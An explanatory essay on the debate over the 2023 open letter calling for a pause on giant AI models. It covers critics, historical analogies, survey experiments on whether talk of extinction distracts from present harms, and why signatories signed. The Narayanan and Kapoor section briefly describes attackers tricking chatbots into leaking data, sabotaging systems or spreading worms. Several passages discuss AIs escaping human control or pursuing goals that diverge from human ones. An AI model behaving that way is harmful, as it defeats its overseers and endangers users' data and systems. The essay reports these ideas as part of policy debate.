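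Russell's statements that spring also contain answers to these questions, though he was not replying to Aaronson. He thought AI might become more powerful than its users, agreed that six months was not enough, and would let a company go ahead once it had made a convincing case for its system's safety. The fourth question applies to him most directly, since he had likened language systems to parrots only a year earlier. But he mainly feared GPT-4's successors, so he did not have to call the same model both stupid and dangerous.

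Aaronson was less convinced of the danger than Yudkowsky or Russell. He could imagine a GPT-5 training run ending with everybody dead, but he found too many gaps in that story, and he could as easily imagine GPT-5 saving the world from various stupidities. He thought one major tragedy caused by a generative model might persuade him to support a pause. LeCun, too, wanted evidence of real harm before acting. Russell's main reply to both was that some first accidents leave nobody able to learn from them.

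### Aircraft, cars and reactors

Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of the AI company Inflection, called it "foolish" for governments to order a six-month halt. He favored learning from accidents, and Business Insider reports his argument that people built cars before they knew about seat belts or crumple zones, and would still be in horse-drawn carriages if they had waited.

Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) reports that Hoffman also accused the letter's authors of "virtue signaling" by claiming that only they truly cared about humanity. Even if he was right about their motives, that would not show that a pause was a mistake. His practical objection was that the letter had damaged its authors' credibility with AI developers, whose help they needed. "It hurts the cause," he said. He had an interest in the matter, since Inflection was building large models itself. Anthony Aguirre, one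 of the institute's founders, replied that rushing towards fundamental disruption was "not necessarily a race you want to win".

Russell also cited cars and aircraft to answer people who said it was impossible to regulate anything. He told the World Economic Forum that people get into cars because rules cover brakes, airbags, crash protection and traffic lights, and board aircraft because governments regulate aircraft design and pilot training. He believed governments felt powerless because they had heard for decades that regulation kills innovation.

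The comparison shows that strict rules and a thriving industry can coexist. On timing, however, the history of these industries supports Hoffman. The United States had no national safety standards for cars until the 1960s, more than half a century after Americans began driving. Aviation also began without licences. Its rules today are closer to what Russell wanted, because a manufacturer must prove a new design safe before it may carry passengers. But regulators could write those tests only after decades of crashes had taught them what to look for. Most people survived to learn from those crashes, which might not be true of an AI disaster.

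Russell answered this point by saying that the 1986 Chernobyl accident had cut the number of new nuclear plants opening each year by a factor of about ten and almost wiped out the industry. Governments that left AI unregulated until its first disaster would therefore harm AI companies too. He thought the world could not risk such a disaster with systems more powerful than those of 2023, because "once you lose control, you don't get it back."

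He overstated the history. More than 400 reactors still operate worldwide. Plants take many years to build, so much of the drop in openings after 1986 reflects earlier decisions, and American utilities had stopped ordering reactors by the end of the 1970s. Chernobyl is also an odd example of what happens without regulation, since Russell said in the same interview that nuclear power had been regulated from the beginning and that almost all of the industry's effort went into safety. It shows that a disaster can happen despite regulation and safety work if builders cut corners. This is more worrying for AI, because Russell believed that most developers did not think about safety at all.

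### The biologists' halt of 1974

Genetic engineering is the only example Russell and the institute used in which researchers stopped voluntarily before an accident. In July 1974 Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA. The halt lasted until about 140 people agreed on rules for the work at the Asilomar conference in February 1975.

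The halt lasted about seven months, close to what the pause letter wanted. But Berg's group asked for it to last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or found ways to keep the organisms from spreading, rather than until a set date. They also named two types of experiment to halt. One would have given bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would have joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria. Biologists could tell from their own plans whether the request applied to them, while somebody planning an AI model could not tell whether it would be "more powerful than GPT-4".

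The scientists who called for a halt to some recombinant DNA experiments in 1974 were among those who would have to stop. They included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had developed the basic method, and Paul Berg, who had already put off his own experiment with a monkey virus after colleagues objected. The best-known signatories of the 2023 letter were mostly professors, writers and business people who were not training giant AI models.

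There was no register of the laboratories able to do the forbidden experiments, but they probably numbered in the dozens, since Cohen and Boyer had described their method only in 1973. An AI pause looks easier to enforce in this respect, because only a handful of companies could train a model larger than GPT-4.

The two cases differ most in their funding. The biologists of 1974 worked mainly at universities on government grants. Stanford applied for a patent on the method that November, but Genentech, which turned it into a business, was not founded until 1976. A biologist who waited risked losing a discovery to a rival. By contrast, private investors put nearly $100 billion into AI in 2022 alone. When the US National Institutes of Health issued binding guidelines in 1976, it could enforce them on the scientists it funded by threatening to withdraw their grants. No public body had comparable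 power over OpenAI or Google.

Ng agreed that the biologists were right to stop, since a new virus could have escaped and infected people, but he saw no realistic risk of AI escaping for decades at least. Russell addressed a different doubt, whether such restraint lasts, and said that the restrictions had eventually led to a ban on heritable changes to the human genome, which had "pretty much held up". In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of gene-edited babies, and a Chinese court later sent him to prison.

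Russell ended the example with Berg's conclusion from a 2008 retrospective. In Russell's summary, it is too late to regulate a new technology once commercial interests begin to dominate the conversation. Russell thought the technology industry already had the kind of influence over governments that oil companies once had. If Berg was right, it was too late for a voluntary halt in AI to work, and the pause would have needed the government moratorium that Ng considered worse than no pause at all.

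## The objection that the letter aimed at the wrong dangers and fed hype

Some critics cared more about the purpose of a pause than about whether it would work. They included researchers whose work the letter cited. The letter's first footnote lists "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the risks of ever-larger language models. The paper's title compares a language model to a parrot because the model repeats patterns from its training text without understanding them. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote the paper, published a reply to the letter on 31 March 2023 through DAIR (2023), Gebru's research institute.

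They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarking synthetic media, which they had proposed themselves in 2021. But they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these and drew readers' attention to imagined machine minds. They blamed longtermism, a school of thought that gives great moral weight to people who may live in the far future, and called it a dangerous ideology. They were concerned about harms that were already happening. Companies were exploiting workers and taking data without permission, synthetic media was spreading, and power was becoming concentrated in a few hands.

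Critics of the letter often combined three claims: that it named the wrong harms, that talk of extreme danger draws attention away from present harms, and that such talk advertises AI products and the firms selling them. A person can accept one of these without the others. According to Techdirt, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan tweeted that fears of machines replacing people were "valid long-term concerns", but that people had repeatedly used them to divert attention from present harms.

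### Which harms the letter named

Bender, Gebru and their co-authors wrote that the letter "addresses none of the ongoing harms". That is too strong, since they had just praised its request for watermarks, which bears on synthetic media. The letter opens with questions about propaganda and lost jobs. In it, the Future of Life Institute also called for liability for harm and for institutions to cope with economic and political disruption, "especially to democracy". The letter's complaint about unelected tech leaders concerns the concentration of power.

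Bender, Gebru and their co-authors were right about much else. The letter contains nothing on racial or sexual bias, on the people who filter a model's training data, or on artists whose work companies took. Its main request would not have affected any system already in use. It left laboratories and independent experts to write the safety protocols. The critics wanted a say for the people most affected, such as gig workers, artists and immigrants facing automated border controls. They did not want academics "financially beholden to Silicon Valley" to decide in place of tech executives, a complaint that applies to many of the professors who signed.

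They were close to Stuart Russell on the burden of proof. They wrote that companies building generative systems should be responsible for making them safe to use, and that people should always know when they are looking at synthetic media. Russell's first proposed rule, against machines impersonating people, has much the same purpose. They also wanted companies to disclose their training data and model designs. Russell doubted that publishing a model's parameters would help, but the training data could show an artist that a company had copied her work, even if nobody understood the resulting network.

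On the same day, Reuters reported the concerns of four cited experts, including Bender, Gebru and Mitchell. The four had co-written two of the twelve works in the footnote. Mitchell, then at the AI company Hugging Face, said the letter took questionable ideas for granted and served the institute's supporters. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," she told the agency.

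The fourth was Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut, who had co-written a paper on how present-day AI could worsen existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of a permanent loss of human control. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that existing systems, besides the harm they do now, can magnify other dangers to humanity. She told Reuters that AI could make decisions about climate change or nuclear war worse without reaching human-level intelligence. Her position doesn't fit either camp, because she took existential risk seriously but thought the letter focused on the wrong AI systems.

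Max Tegmark replied for the Future of Life Institute that citing someone "just means we claim they're endorsing that sentence". That sentence was about the profound risks posed by AI systems with "human-competitive intelligence". Bender, Gebru and their co-authors treated that phrase as hype, and Dori-Hacohen argued that the risks do not depend on such intelligence, so Tegmark's defence fails for both papers. His argument that people should take both short-term and long-term risks seriously was stronger. Dan Hendrycks, another cited researcher and the director of the Center for AI Safety, stood by the letter because he thought it sensible to consider seemingly unlikely events that would be devastating.

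WIRED reported in *In Sudden Alarm, Tech Doyens Call for a Pause on ChatGPT* that Ken Holstein, who studies human-computer interaction at Carnegie Mellon University, asked the institute to remove his name a day after he signed, while scientists were arguing about what to demand. He still worried that the industry was moving too fast for regulators. According to IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine, one AI ethicist thought the letter usefully drew attention to problems such as voice cloning, but that nobody could act on it or enforce it.

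### Narayanan and Kapoor's alternative list

Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor wrote the most detailed version of the objection in *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, on their blog AI Snake Oil. They agreed that misinformation, the effect on work, and safety were three of the main risks of AI, but argued that the letter focused on a speculative form of each and left out the form already hurting people.

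| The letter's question | Narayanan and Kapoor's objection | The harm they would tackle |
|---|---|---|
| Should machines flood people with propaganda and untruth? | Writing disinformation is easy, and spreading it is the hard part | People relying on plausible answers that are false |
| Should people automate away all the jobs? | Scores on human exams show little about usefulness at work | Companies using artists' work without pay and gaining power over workers |
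| Should people risk creating minds that replace them, or losing control? | The worry is distant and has taken resources from urgent problems | Attackers tricking chatbots into leaking data or doing damage |

On misinformation, they pointed out that language models able to write propaganda had been freely available for some time without any prominent case of people using them that way. Their example of carelessness was the news site CNET, which used an automated tool to draft 77 financial articles and later found errors in 41 of them. They took the letter's question to be only about malicious campaigns, but its word "untruth" also covers CNET's articles.

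Their point about distribution is a good answer to Russell's example of misuse, in which a propagandist sends a million personal messages about Ukraine. He told the World Economic Forum that if the messages worked on a tenth of their readers, the propagandist could write to 50 million people that afternoon. Russell assumed the 10 percent, and he did not explain how a stranger's message would reach a million people and win their trust. But the absence of known campaigns by March 2023 is weak evidence about what cheaper and better models would make possible.

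On jobs, the letter claimed that AI was becoming "human-competitive at general tasks". Its sources were OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 and Microsoft's "sparks" paper, and both companies had a commercial interest in the claim. Narayanan and Kapoor were justified in saying that the letter took sellers at their word. However, their doubts were about GPT-4, and the letter was about what would come after it. They noted that companies had paid workers less than two dollars an hour to filter toxic content for ChatGPT, and they suggested taxing AI companies to pay for the arts.

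The security risks they described fall between today's errors and a loss of control. Users had already extracted confidential details from nearly every chatbot by wording their requests cleverly. If companies connected such chatbots to people's accounts and software, an attacker could make an assistant reveal personal data or shut down a system. Attackers might even create worms that spread from one assistant to another. None of these attacks requires a model more powerful than GPT-4.

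Narayanan and Kapoor also thought the letter borrowed its "containment mindset" from nuclear weapons, and that it suited language models badly. Nobody can contain software like the compressed version of Meta's LLaMA, which had abilities in the same class as GPT-3 but took up 4 gigabytes and ran on a 2020 laptop. They expected new abilities and dangers to come mainly from connecting models to other programs, and they wanted product-safety and consumer-protection rules that differed between, say, search engines and medical assistants.

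Russell did think in terms of containment and often compared AI with nuclear power. He told the World Economic Forum that he had "some sympathy" with regulating uses instead of models, because somebody can misuse a pocket calculator to work out a lethal dose. But a calculator only outputs a number, while a language model can output a racist insult or an accusation against a real person. When companies responded to such outputs by teaching users to avoid certain prompts, he called it blaming the victim. In the same interview, he explained that models repeat stereotypes because stereotypes are common in their training text.

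So Russell was thinking about present harms that spring, and he described several that Gebru or Narayanan might have chosen. He still signed a letter whose main request addressed none of them. The containment argument also applies better to small models such as LLaMA than to the giant ones the letter was about.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

The charge of distraction was widespread by June 2023. Nature's editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* argued that doomsday talk allowed a homogeneous group of executives and technologists to dominate the debate about regulation. This causal claim can in principle be tested, but few people had tested it when the argument was at its peak.

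The best test so far comes from two political scientists at the University of Zurich. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, report three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants. They recruited participants through the Prolific platform, balanced the samples by sex and political leaning, and registered their hypotheses before collecting the data. The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

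Hoes and Gilardi divided participants into four groups. One read five headlines and opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another read about its immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the headlines differed in subject but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

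If talk of extinction distracts people from immediate harms, those who read about it should rate those harms lower. The table shows how the ratings changed, and its last column gives roughly how often chance alone would produce a change that large, corrected for multiple comparisons.

| What people rated about immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change after existential-risk headlines | Adjusted probability |
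|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | February | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | June | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | June | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Their likelihood | May | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Their likelihood | June | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Their impact | May | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Their impact | June | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

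Six of the seven changes are in the opposite direction to what the distraction hypothesis predicts. The exception is the drop of 0.42 in May, which narrowly misses statistical significance at the 0.05 level. Hoes and Gilardi did not replicate it in June with a larger sample. The June result had an uncorrected p-value of 0.45, which implies a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way. A true drop of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale is therefore unlikely, at least among Americans recruited this way.

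Chance doesn't easily explain the gap between the May and June results. Half of the May participants were British, and each May participant rated one randomly chosen immediate harm, while the June participants rated all of them. Either difference might have contributed to the gap. June participants rated immediate harms well above existential ones for both capability and likelihood, whatever they had read.

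The experiments can't settle the whole dispute. Participants read five headlines and answered at once, which is unlike months of news coverage. They could also raise every rating, because rating one risk higher on a ten-point scale didn't require rating another lower. Bender, Gebru and Narayanan were worried about scarce things, such as newspaper space, legislative time and research money. If a story about extinction replaces one about wrongful arrests, a comparison with people who read nothing will not show the loss. Hoes claimed only that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" at the expense of alertness to present problems, according to the University of Zurich.

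The evidence about institutions is thinner and mixed. Supporters of the distraction argument could fairly cite the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, where three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to extinction and one with democracy, rights and fairness. *Big bang, low bar*, which defends attention to existential risk in reply to the Nature editorial, notes that the subject had also reached the White House and the European Parliament.

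Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, attribute the summit's emphasis to its international setting, noting that climate summits also put global warming ahead of local air pollution. They point out that President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, disinformation and lost jobs. In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. The veto is now a weaker example, because California passed a law on frontier models the following year.

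Funding did not obviously shrink either. The Ford Foundation gave DAIR $1 million over three years in 2021 and $1.1 million over two years in August 2023. But foundations may take years to change their priorities, and nobody knows what DAIR would have received without the alarm about extinction. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, so he had a stake in the answer, but he and his colleagues conceded that some trade-offs are real. For example, removing racist and toxic material from training data helps with present harms, but somebody who fears extinction might consider it useless.

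*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) still calls the question contested. It treats Hoes and Gilardi's results as evidence against a simple distraction effect on individuals, but considers the effects on agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention an open question.

There is also a practical reason to talk about present harms. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) conclude from public opinion research and their own test of messages on 1,063 people that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public pressure. People become more concerned when they hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. If that is right, a campaigner whose main fear is loss of control might get further by talking about unemployment.

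### Whether the warnings advertised the products

Narayanan and Kapoor called the letter an example of "criti-hype", criticism that repeats a seller's exaggerated claims while objecting to the product. They thought it portrayed the companies as "creators of otherworldly tools", and expected the exaggeration to help them further by giving them a reason to keep their models closed to outside researchers. Bender, Gebru and their co-authors worried more about users, who might trust ChatGPT's answers too readily if they imagined a mind behind them. They also argued that talk of powerful digital minds shifts responsibility from the builders to the machine. Nature's editors thought such talk encouraged investment and weakened the case for regulation. Bender and Alex Hanna later dismissed "glorified press releases about existential risks" in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus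 on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*.

The letter did make OpenAI look further ahead than it was. The version that WIRED first quoted described GPT-5 as "currently-being-trained", which OpenAI denied, and the final version omits the phrase. Russell added to this impression when he told the World Economic Forum that in a week or two people had added "hundreds of millions or billions of human-sized intellects to the world". His account of the CAPTCHA test also gave GPT-4 too much credit. But in the same interview he said that these systems were not AGI, as far as anyone could tell, that they invented facts, and that they seemed to lack a consistent model of the world.

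Even if the warnings are exaggerated, the hype charge holds in full only if they make people think more highly of AI products and this leads to more sales, more investment or weaker rules. Hoes and Gilardi found that, in February and June 2024, headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause such disasters by 0.28 and 0.25 points on the five-point scale. This fits the idea that warnings make AI seem more powerful, but a person can believe that a system might help cause a catastrophe without believing that it would be good at a task like accounting, or wanting to buy it.

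Nobody seems to have run a comparable experiment on hype. Hoes and Gilardi measured the "perceived power of AI" in their May survey, but they do not give the result in the article's main text. Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that talk of existential risk had increased hype or investment. Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold between 2022 and 2023, to $25.2 billion, and they thought ChatGPT was the simpler explanation for both the money and the alarm. That is plausible but would be hard to disprove, because ChatGPT, the letter and the boom arrived within months of each other. The lack of evidence is a reason to doubt confident claims in either direction.

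OpenAI had already cited safety as a reason for its secrecy about GPT-4 before the letter came out, which weakens one part of the charge. Companies evidently could use danger to justify secrecy, but OpenAI did not need the Future of Life Institute to suggest it. Swoboda and colleagues add that frightening the public is a risky way for a company to avoid regulation, since frightened voters may ask for more of it.

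Yann LeCun had a related complaint. Russell recalled in an interview that LeCun had called him and others prophets of doom the day before. Russell answered, "We're not predicting doom. We're saying we need to work on containment." He said people would get safe and beneficial systems if they did the work properly, and otherwise would not. The distinction is sound, since an engineer who reports a crack in a bridge is not forecasting its collapse. But it answers LeCun better than it answers Gebru or Narayanan, because a conditional warning can take up as much of a legislature's time as a prediction and can make a product sound just as formidable.

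### Musk's signature, money and company

Elon Musk's signature made the charge of self-interest easy to believe. He had given OpenAI early funding and later left on poor terms. Computing's *'AI doom' letter sparks a backlash* reported opponents' complaint that many of those causing the problems had signed. Musk was the obvious target, and another was Emad Mostaque, whose company Stability AI was building generative models. Dori-Hacohen found it "pretty rich" that Musk had signed a warning about propaganda. Groups such as Common Cause had documented a rise in misinformation on Twitter after he bought it, and she said Twitter's planned charges for research data were already hampering her laboratory's work on misinformation.

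He had also given the institute $10 million for research on AI safety in 2015, according to the EA Forum's *Elon Musk*. His foundation gave about $4.2 million more in 2021, making it the institute's "largest listed donor", as PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* put it. Fortune (2022) mentions a gift of $4 million, probably the same one, and describes Musk as an adviser to the institute.

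Reuters at first called the Musk Foundation the Future of Life Institute's primary donor, then corrected this to "a major donor". The correction matters because Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, also gave money in 2021, and the institute calls him "our largest donor by far" in its *Finances*. The list behind PC Gamer's description presumably left out his gift. The institute now refuses money from AI companies, including Musk's.

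The most awkward fact is Musk's own AI company, xAI. Newspapers reported in April 2023 that he had registered it in Nevada on 9 March, about two weeks before the date on the letter, and he announced it in July. A newcomer stood to gain from a pause that let rivals catch up with OpenAI. *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI*, a blog post on spinellis.gr, complains that some of those rivals employed signatories. Fortune (2024) reported that when Musk was recruiting researchers for xAI in May 2024, after announcing new funding, LeCun reminded him that he had signed a letter asking for a pause.

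Tegmark told Reuters that Musk had no role in drafting the letter, and called the idea that Musk was trying to slow down the competition "quite hilarious". Even if Musk's motives were entirely commercial, that would do little to weaken the case for a pause, which Bengio and Russell made without owning a rival to OpenAI. The accusation also fits poorly with the charge that the letter fed hype, since free advertising for OpenAI would be a poor way for a competitor to slow it down. The letter could have both raised OpenAI's reputation and delayed its next model, but critics who suspected a plan behind it had to decide whom it was meant to help.

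Musk's 2015 donation funded the Future of Life Institute's first grant programme for AI safety, and the institute's early grant to Russell probably came from it. That grant does little to explain why he signed the letter in 2023, since he took up AI safety before the institute existed.

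## What other signatories said they meant by signing

Gillian Hadfield seems to be the only one of Russell's closest colleagues on the list who explained her signature in public. She said on the Canadian television programme The Agenda on 11 May 2023, "I signed the letter so that we'd be having this conversation," according to *Risk and uncertainty*, from the Schwartz Reisman Institute, which she directed. She was also a senior policy adviser to OpenAI at the time.

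The Rotman School of Management, where Hadfield also taught, published a condensed transcript in which she is blunter. She said she had signed, but not because she thought it essential to stop progress, and that she did not believe people were "on a precipice". Another guest, the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, called the letter "a piece of hysteria" and asked why anyone would want to wait for a cure for cancer. Hadfield agreed that nobody should want to wait, but argued that medical research takes place within a system of trials and approvals, and that governments had built nothing like it for AI.

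She objected mainly that private laboratories were deciding among themselves how to train a model, when to release it, to whom and with what limits. She acknowledged that people at OpenAI cared a good deal about safety, but she wanted the public to make these choices democratically, with help from experts outside engineering. Her objection is close to the letter's complaint about unelected tech leaders.

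Hadfield worried about autonomous programs that were already trading on financial markets and screening job applicants, and about what would happen to economic and social systems as companies added more of them. She disagreed with Russell about the danger, and did not think it lay in a "rogue AI" that develops its own goals and sets out to kill everyone. A program can damage economic and social systems while doing exactly what its owner wants, so designing it to be unsure of its owner's preferences would be only a partial remedy.

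Her first proposal was also milder than Russell's. She wanted a national registry in which companies would give the government, though not the public, basic information about their models, much as people register cars. If a training method turned out to be dangerous, officials would know who was using it. Companies would not have to prove a system safe to register it. The Varsity's *Leaders at U of T ask developers to hit the brakes* (2023) describes her plan for the rules themselves, written with Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, which would require developers to buy oversight from independent regulatory firms. Like Reid Hoffman, she drew on the history of the car, but she reached the opposite conclusion. The rules for cars had taken about 50 years to build, and she thought AI was spreading too fast for governments to wait for experience again.

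On 30 May, 19 days after the broadcast, the Center for AI Safety released a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The Varsity reported that Hadfield signed it too. Her signature does not necessarily contradict her remarks about rogue AI, because the statement does not specify how extinction would happen. Someone could sign it because they fear malicious use or think the uncertainty is large.

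### Colleagues who left only a signature

Bart Selman is also on the Center for AI Safety's list. His only published explanation is a short answer, on the Future of Life Institute's *Bart Selman* page, to the question of why he cares about existential safety. He wrote that AI was improving rapidly and that nobody could fully understand its future path, so the field should "devote research resources" to guarding against existential risks. He called for research, as the group had in 2015, but did not mention the letter, so any explanation of why he went further in 2023 would be a guess.

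Michael Wellman, Mark Nitzberg and Andrew Critch do not seem to have published any reasons for signing. Nitzberg's 2019 article with Russell on an FDA for algorithms suggests that he wanted companies to test systems first, but it does not explain why he supported a pause on training.

Wellman may not have signed, since the only evidence is his name on an early copy of the list. Patriquin (2023) reported on 29 March, in *Yoshua Bengio signs open letter calling for a six-month halt*, that Bill Gates's name had disappeared from the list and that other people denied signing.

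### What signatories told two MIT students

The best evidence on the wider group comes from *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023), in which two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) set out to learn why people had signed. They suspected that the public had put hundreds of little-known experts into one "letter supporter" bucket. They emailed the first hundred signatories who had public addresses and nearly every early signatory connected with MIT, who they thought were more likely to reply. From 143 emails they received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 people, who included retired academics, working researchers, law professors and company heads on five continents.

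People too busy for an interview could fill in a form that asked them to rate their agreement with statements from 1 to 5. It separated the opinion that a moratorium was necessary from the opinion that one would happen, which commentators had usually conflated. Almost none of the people interviewed had signed with much hope of a six-month pause, and several doubted that it was even the right step. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, did not believe that any signatory expected one.

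Support for the letter's contents also varied among signatories. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, thought both the request and the reasons given for it were wrong. One anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter. Benjamin Rosman, who runs a robotics laboratory at the University of the Witwatersrand in South Africa, described the usual attitude when he said that nobody agrees with everything in such a document, but "on average the sentiment is aligned with what I believe."

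Struckman and Kupiec also report that a large majority did not "envision the apocalyptic scenario" that parts of the letter warn about. They take that phrase from one anonymous signatory and give no count, so it is hard to tell how many people rejected the scenario and how many were just focused on other concerns.

The respondents hoped to influence developers, regulators and the public. Peter Reiner, a professor of psychiatry at the University of British Columbia who works on the ethics of neuroscience, had developers in mind. He thought the letter gave "some cover to companies for being cautious", since a firm that slowed down alone would lose ground to its rivals. He believed the companies had slowed down, though he granted that nobody could know. The public evidence for a slowdown was thin, since OpenAI may have planned to hold off on a successor to GPT-4 before the letter came out.

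Perilli did not think the letter would restrain developers, because he believed people with a once-in-a-lifetime chance to build AGI would not let researchers or ethicists get in the way. He signed because the letter would attract the press and regulators. Alan Winfield, a robot ethicist at the University of the West of England, said that a thousand signatures would make no difference but regulators would. John Edwards, an emeritus professor at Aston Business School, doubted that even regulators would, because he thought governments understood technology mainly as a source of tax revenue.

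The third audience was the public, with whom the signatories could most plausibly claim success. Joe Kwon, who works on making models behave as expected in unfamiliar situations, said he would be happy if the letter drew attention to the risks and to proposed rules, even if the moratorium failed.

Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" but signed because he saw the letter as the first public statement by many technology leaders that AI is too important to leave to the free market. "Doomsday is not upon us," he told the students, adding that he was not saying whether it was coming. He was worried about more convincing phishing emails, office workers losing their jobs, and recommendation algorithms that show people different realities to make money. Russell often uses the last example too. But Vardi was also one of three respondents who raised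 the possibility of regulating advanced AI as tightly as nuclear and biological weapons.

James Koppel, a software engineer with an MIT doctorate, did fear human extinction. He thought nobody could safely develop systems more powerful than GPT-4, and argued that even a 1 percent chance of wiping out humanity was reason enough not to try. He said he would do a lot to convince one person to take the risk more seriously.

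Many respondents worried about the same harms as the letter's opponents, and most of them mentioned lost jobs. Winfield was angry that technology companies hire content moderators cheaply in poorer countries to look at disturbing material all day without psychological support. Timnit Gebru and her co-authors had criticized the letter for ignoring such harms, but Winfield evidently did not see the omission as a reason not to sign.

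### How far to trust the sample

Struckman and Kupiec wrote the paper for a course and warn at the start that it has not been peer reviewed. They also call their sample exceptionally small and admit to "unabashed sampling bias". About one in four of the people they wrote to contributed. The 37 contributors were far from a random sample, but even if they had been, a finding that half of them held some opinion would have a margin of error of about 16 percentage points either way. The bias could run in either direction, since someone embarrassed by headlines about doomsday might have replied to correct the record, and someone frightened might have replied to be heard.

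The students also recruited from the top of the list, where the Future of Life Institute had approached people individually. The tens of thousands who later signed through an online form may have taken the pause more literally. At least one interviewee had not signed the letter: Yu-Ting Kuo, a former Microsoft vice-president whom the paper quotes on bad actors and on the values built into products. All the interviewees approved how the students portrayed them, which guards against misquotation but gave them a chance to soften what they had said.

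Signatories who explained their reasons elsewhere gave similar ones. Pierre Baldi, a computer scientist at the University of California, Irvine, signed on the first day. According to Murray (2023), he had "some doubts" that a real worldwide pause was possible, but thought the letter would help raise awareness either way. A columnist for Big Think called the letter imperfect, but thought the need for a strong statement mattered far more than questions about enforcement. Nell Watson, an early signatory, wrote in *Statement on the Open Letter on AI* that she was glad it had "made a stir". She was more hopeful than most about what might follow, citing the treaties on nuclear tests, the ozone layer and acid rain. These accounts are also self-selected, but they make it unlikely that the MIT results only reflect which signatories two students happened to reach.

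### Russell and the sample

Russell hoped mainly for a serious conversation and, like the respondents, expected little of the pause itself. He also shared the concern at the root of nearly every interviewee's fears, that people don't understand these models. Struckman and Kupiec describe it using his story about Sébastien Bubeck, who had no idea whether GPT-4 had goals. Camilo Rojas of the MIT Media Lab called such models "so uninterpretable" that people often have no idea what the models are doing. Winfield thought it was bad engineering to release products nobody understands.

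One respondent, Andrew Barto, went further and made Russell's argument against fixed objectives almost exactly. Barto helped found reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns by pursuing a fixed objective in the form of a numerical reward. Citing the mathematician Norbert Wiener, he said that a system will find something that optimises the objective people specify, but that they do not know beforehand what it will find. He did not recommend preference uncertainty, and he worried that regulation might hold back research.

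Losing control to systems more capable than people was central to Russell's case, whereas most of the respondents either did not expect it or worried more about fraud, unemployment and the power of a few companies. But Rosman, who worried mostly about scams, jobs and the health of democracies, also said that with AI there might be a future in which "you only have one shot at getting something right". Russell made the same argument when he said that people who lose control do not get it back.

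### Yoshua Bengio's reasons

Bengio expected no more of the letter than Russell did. In his published answers to questions about it, he called the hope of slowing the companies slim but thought it worth starting a discussion that included all of society. He wrote that he probably would not have signed such a letter a year earlier, but had changed his mind because AI was advancing faster than he had expected. ChatGPT had also changed how companies behaved, and he feared that in the rush they would abandon the habits of openness they had built up over the previous decade.

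He mainly feared what people would do with the models. Machines could now pass for human in conversation, which somebody could exploit for political manipulation, and more powerful tools might concentrate power in a few people, companies or countries. He insisted that the letter did not claim GPT-4 would become autonomous and threaten humanity, a claim he called "technically wrong". He thought somebody might one day build autonomous systems whose behaviour departs from human goals, and he wanted researchers to study that risk too, but he found it much harder to predict.

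Bengio also distanced himself from longtermism, the school of thought that Gebru and her co-authors blamed for the letter. He proposed weighing each risk by its size and probability, and thought that distant risks were more uncertain and should not displace concern for harm to people alive today. When asked whether fears about AI were science fiction, he cited documented harms such as discrimination and armed drones. Those harms are a good reason for regulation, but his answer did not address the question, because present discrimination is not evidence about future loss of control.

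Bengio also proposed a different remedy from Russell, who wanted the field to rebuild AI on new foundations. Bengio wanted public money for AI systems devoted to neglected needs such as health research and climate change. He thought people were far less likely to misuse these than a general system like GPT-4. He also suspected that many people inside the companies hoped for regulation, because the less cautious firms had held the advantage since ChatGPT. Reiner's idea of giving companies cover rests on the same suspicion.

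### Did they sign something they did not believe?

In August 2023 WIRED presented the MIT study as showing that signatories had lent their names to a view that many of them did not hold. That is fair for the people Struckman and Kupiec reached, if the view is that AI is likely to cause a catastrophe on the scale of extinction. The data do not support extending that claim to all signatories, and "did not hold" is stronger than the interviews justify for people like Vardi, who declined to say whether doomsday was coming.

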